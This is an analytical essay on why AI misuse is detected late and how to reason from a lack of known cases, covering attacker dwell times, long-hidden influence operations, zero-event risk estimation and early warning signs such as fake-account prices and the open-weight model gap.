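Security companies track "dwell time", the number of days an attacker spends inside a network before someone notices. Google's Mandiant investigators spent more than 500,000 hours on break-ins in 2025. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median dwell time of 14 days overall, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans who had taken remote IT jobs under false identities.

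Attackers who used a program called BRICKSTORM stayed hidden for nearly 400 days. They installed it on network devices that cannot run ordinary security software. Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, so the records of how the attackers got in were gone by the time anyone looked.

SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), an article on IBM's annual study, gives longer delays, with a mean of 183 days to identify a breach and 64 more to contain it. The samples differ, and a few very long cases raise a mean much more than a median. If an organisation discovers nine break-ins after 10 days and a tenth after 1,000, the median is 10 days and the mean is 109. Both studies also leave out break-ins that nobody has found yet, so the true delays are probably longer.

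These delays hide some misuse for a time, even if someone eventually discovers every case. The next table assumes that new cases of misuse start at a steady rate during the year, and that each undiscovered case has the same chance of being found on any given day.

| Median time to discovery | Share discovered by the end of the same year |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 94% |
| 122 days | 58% |
| 400 days | 26% |
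| 5 years | 7% |

The earlier assumption that half of the detected operations become public in time is therefore reasonable for espionage with a median delay of 122 days, if publication follows quickly, but it is far too optimistic for the slowest discoveries.

Secondary Infektion was a Russian influence operation that spread false stories and forged documents, mostly to set Western countries against one another and against Ukraine. It ran for more than five years, from January 2014, before Facebook exposed a few of its accounts in May 2019. Researchers at Graphika followed those leads, and *Exposing Secondary Infektion* (Nimmo, Francois and colleagues, 2020) describes at least 2,500 items on more than 300 platforms, in seven languages. The operators typically created an account, posted once and abandoned the account in less than an hour, so finding one post rarely led investigators to the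 next.

Other influence operations lasted as long or longer. EU DisinfoLab (2020) described a pro-Indian network that had been running since 2005. The network used the identities of defunct UN-accredited organisations and the name of a human rights scholar who had died in 2006. (EU DisinfoLab later published a right of reply from some of those concerned.) CyberScoop reported that in 2022 Twitter and Meta removed accounts from a series of covert pro-Western campaigns that had run for almost five years.

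These operations are not typical, because people remember them partly for how long they lasted. Researchers and journalists exposed DCWeekly's use of AI after about three months. But nobody can yet have observed a five-year detection lag for propaganda written with ChatGPT, which has existed for only four years. A group that began using ChatGPT on the day of its release and stayed hidden as long as Secondary Infektion did would not be discovered until about March 2028.

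With the same delay, an operation that adopted the full GPT-2 in November 2019 would have come to light by March 2025. Nobody has publicly identified one. This is better evidence that there was little to find than OpenAI had in 2019, but evidence also disappears over time. Nimmo and colleagues thought it highly likely that platforms had already deleted a significant part of what Secondary Infektion posted, often for breaking spam rules.

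Secondary Infektion also suggests that hidden misuse is not necessarily more dangerous than misuse that is detected. Almost none of its posts drew any measurable response. The main exception was its leak of apparently genuine documents about trade talks between Britain and the United States, shortly before the 2019 British election. The operators avoided detection by abandoning each account after one post, but this gave up any chance of building an audience. An influence operation has to reach people to affect them, and some of those people may report it. An absence of known cases is therefore better evidence against large, effective propaganda campaigns than against small, ineffective ones. Espionage does not involve this trade-off because it does not need an audience.

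Investigators can also discover an attack but miss AI's role in it. Kutscher wrote that Mandiant did not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, and that most successful break-ins still came from basic human and technical failures. Mandiant was well placed to judge how attackers got in, and it did find malware that queried language models, but a stolen password looks the same whether a person or a model typed it in.

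### The rare catastrophe

Everyone would know about an attack that killed a million people, though they might not know that AI had helped. Since no such attack is known, almost certainly none has happened, but we can infer very little from this about the chance that one will.

Suppose one analyst puts the yearly chance of such an attack at 1% and another puts it at 0.1%. The first estimate implies an average of 10,000 deaths a year and the second 1,000, so the difference matters a great deal for how much a government should spend on prevention. Yet ten years without an attack would be only slight evidence for the lower estimate, because the probability of that happening is 90% under the higher estimate and 99% under the lower. It would take about 250 years without an attack, with nothing else changing, to favour the lower estimate by ten to one.

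Engineers who try to prevent industrial accidents have long had to estimate the likelihood of disasters that have not happened. *What To Do When Nothing Has Happened* summarises a 2011 article by Raymond Freeman, who found 13 ways of doing this. Simple methods can disagree widely. After ten years without an attack, the reasoning behind the rule of three gives an upper limit of 26% on the yearly probability. Treating the record as half an event in ten years gives 5%. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary year with an attack and one without, gives about 8%. None of these figures draws on information about weapons, laboratories or terrorists, which a useful estimate would need.

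Analysts can do better by dividing an attack into steps, such as obtaining a dangerous microbe, growing enough of it and spreading it, and collecting evidence about each step separately. But the problem with upper limits returns here, because *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several upper limits compounds their pessimism. If an analyst multiplies the worst plausible figures for every step, the result is much more extreme than the worst plausible figure for the whole attack.

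Preparations for such an attack are also hard to see. Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that capable models which run on local hardware remove the chance to detect their misuse for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. This is true of conversations with the model, but the project as a whole is easier to detect because the group still has to buy materials, find somewhere to work and test what it makes, and each of these steps can attract attention. Monitoring suppliers and laboratories may therefore provide more warning than monitoring chatbots.

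Low-end misuse gives monitors a chance to learn from their mistakes. A company that misses the first thousand spammers can still build a filter for the next thousand. But if the first known case is a pandemic, monitors discover their mistake too late to prevent mass harm.

### When "it is only late" becomes an excuse

The simplest explanation for a quiet period is that few people want to misuse the technology in the way the experts feared, and nothing so far rules this out. Someone who believes the misuse is only delayed can explain away every quiet year by saying it will come in the next. Kapoor and Narayanan made this complaint in 2023 about years of warnings over language models.

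The political scientist Jacob Shapiro took a similar view of influence operations in an October 2025 talk, which CREST's *Disinformation* (2025) summarises. Shapiro said that online political influence efforts had peaked in 2018, that only China and Russia were still launching new operations, and that people often overstate their effects. Shapiro saw little evidence that language models were amplifying propaganda.

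Later disclosures weaken part of that account. OpenAI dated Iran's use of invented journalists to July 2025, three months before the talk, but did not reveal it until October 2026. Anthropic has since described an operation directed from the United Arab Emirates. The claim about small effects has held up better, because most of the AI-assisted operations found since reached few people.

A claim about delay is testable when it includes a bottleneck, a date and a sign. The bottleneck is whatever stops offenders now, as the lack of a safe way to collect payment once held back ransomware. The date is the point by which the misuse should have begun, either a calendar date or a set period after the bottleneck disappears. The sign is something observers should see if the claim is right, preferably before the serious harm.

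For example, a forecaster might say that propagandists still employ people to review AI-written posts because the models make too many embarrassing mistakes. The forecaster expects commercial spam firms to dismiss their reviewers, and state propaganda offices to start posting unread text, within two years of models making fewer than one such mistake in 10,000 posts. This claim is tested only if models become that reliable. If they do, and the reviewers still have their jobs two years later, the forecaster was wrong that mistakes were the reason for employing them.

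Committing to a date also changes the arithmetic. Suppose an analyst gives even odds to two theories. According to one, large-scale misuse will never come. According to the other, it will begin within five years and is equally likely to begin in any of them, and everyone will notice when it does. Each quiet year now counts against the theory of delay:

| Quiet years | Probability of delay, with a five-year deadline | Probability of delay, with no deadline |
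|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 44% | 50% |
| 3 | 29% | 50% |
| 4 | 17% | 50% |
| 5 | 0% | 50% |

The theory without a deadline loses no support when a year passes with no known cases, because it never predicted that any would appear by then. Poor visibility would slow the decline in the middle column, since misuse could occur during a year without being detected.

People who think the risk is low can avoid being wrong in the same way. When investigators find no operations, these people say that propagandists are not interested in AI. When investigators find dozens, they say that the operations have no effect. Both statements may be true, but they should say in advance what audience size or change in opinion would count as an effect. Kapoor and Narayanan came close to doing this in 2023, when they set a deadline of a few months after the LLaMA leak.

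### What to watch before the first confirmed case

Because cases are confirmed late, monitors also need to watch for changes that would make misuse easier or show that offenders are preparing for it. These changes don't prove that misuse is happening, so any of them can cause a false alarm.

The most direct sign is an easing bottleneck. Software makers often publish the code that fixes a security flaw before users receive the update, and a skilled attacker can study the fix to work out the flaw. In October 2026, *Open-weight models*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 had done this for six releases of the Firefox web browser. It produced working attacks that needed one click from the victim and cost roughly $1,000 each. A monitor who knew that attackers had been held back by a lack of this skill could have treated the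 result as a warning to shorten the gap between publishing a fix and delivering it. The following month, Google described an automated system that attacked recently patched software.

Low-end misuse inside a single network can provide a warning. Kutscher describes criminals who break in with malicious adverts or similar tricks and then pass their access to a ransomware group. The median time between the break-in and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds by 2025. In 2025, 30% of ransomware attacks started from an earlier compromise, twice the share in 2024. Kutscher therefore advises companies to treat routine malware alerts as urgent.

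This is some of the best evidence that petty misuse can warn of serious misuse, but it applies only to individual victims. Like the histories of spam and phishing, it doesn't show how often petty misuse leads to nothing worse. If only a tiny share of compromises end in ransomware, most of the urgent alerts will be false alarms.

Prices can reveal activity whose organisers stay hidden. Most platforms require a phone number that can receive a code before someone can open an account, and some businesses sell access to such numbers in bulk. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index that tracks these businesses' daily prices for more than 500 platforms. In the year to July 2025, the average price was $4.93 for a number in Japan, $0.26 in the United States and $0.08 in Russia.

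The Cambridge researchers found that in the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of a fake account rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp. They found no link between elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram. They think this is because Telegram and WhatsApp accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so an operator needs numbers from the country holding the election. A fake Facebook account registered in Russia can comment on an American election without most readers noticing where it came from.

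A rise in price could therefore signal an influence operation weeks before anyone finds the accounts, but it could also mean that supply has fallen. For example, Russia recently banned people from registering accounts on behalf of others, and sellers stopped offering Russian numbers. Demand could also come from domestic parties and ordinary marketers, who buy fake accounts too. The researchers acknowledge that states are hard to see in this market because they often have their own equipment, so flat prices are poor evidence that no state is preparing an operation.

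Judging by these prices, the cost of fake accounts is not a bottleneck. At the global average of $0.10 for an account on X, the 1,140 accounts in the 2023 cryptocurrency botnet would cost $114. Raising the price might deter the cheapest schemes, but anyone who can afford an office could easily pay several times as much.

Spammers' tactics are worth watching because spammers quickly learn which ways of reaching people work. DiResta and Goldstein found that some Facebook spam pages had switched from posting links to posting eye-catching AI images, with the link in the first comment. They suspected that Facebook's recommendations had helped these pages spread. Posts from sources users didn't follow rose from 8% of what people saw in their feeds in the second quarter of 2021 to 24% in the third quarter of 2023. A page could therefore reach people without first gaining followers, which eased the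 distribution bottleneck for everyone, including propagandists.

A monitor who saw spammers exploiting the change could have warned about political uses before seeing any. The warning would be about the method, not the order in which groups would adopt it. Spies and political networks were using AI-generated faces soon after the software came out, so a monitor who watched only spammers would have missed them.

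The release of a comparable open-weight model is the sign whose date is easiest to establish. It gives capable AI to people whom companies had banned or refused. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its general capability index. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that a British government institute put the gap in hacking skills at four to seven months.

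*How far behind are open models?* estimated the gap at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the longer estimate may be more accurate for unfamiliar tasks.

Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this gap an "adaptation buffer". When a leading model first shows a dangerous ability, society learns what many more people will soon be able to do and has limited time to prepare. The buffer is short because the cost of reproducing an ability falls quickly. Toner therefore thinks that trying to stop a dangerous ability from spreading indefinitely would need ever more intrusive surveillance and still fail.

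The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes that enforcing the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even though the weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already urged more attention to preparing society, alongside efforts to change what the models can do.

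Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay open releases of the most dangerous abilities for a limited time, and researchers can get better at forecasting which abilities are coming, so preparations start sooner. During the buffer, governments could help power and water companies improve their computer security, require companies that make DNA to screen orders, and stockpile protective equipment. Toner offers these as examples and leaves the details to specialists.

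Waiting for a confirmed case could use up the whole buffer before open-weight models catch up. Suppose offenders take two months to adopt a new closed model, investigators take another four to find them (about the median for espionage), and publication takes three more. The first public case would then appear nine months after the release. If open-weight models are four to seven months behind, a comparable one would already have been available for anyone to download for two to five months.

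Toner does not claim that adaptation will always work. New techniques could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. Some defences take far longer than a few months to build. If AI advances fast enough, several dangerous abilities could spread at once while governments are still preparing for the first.
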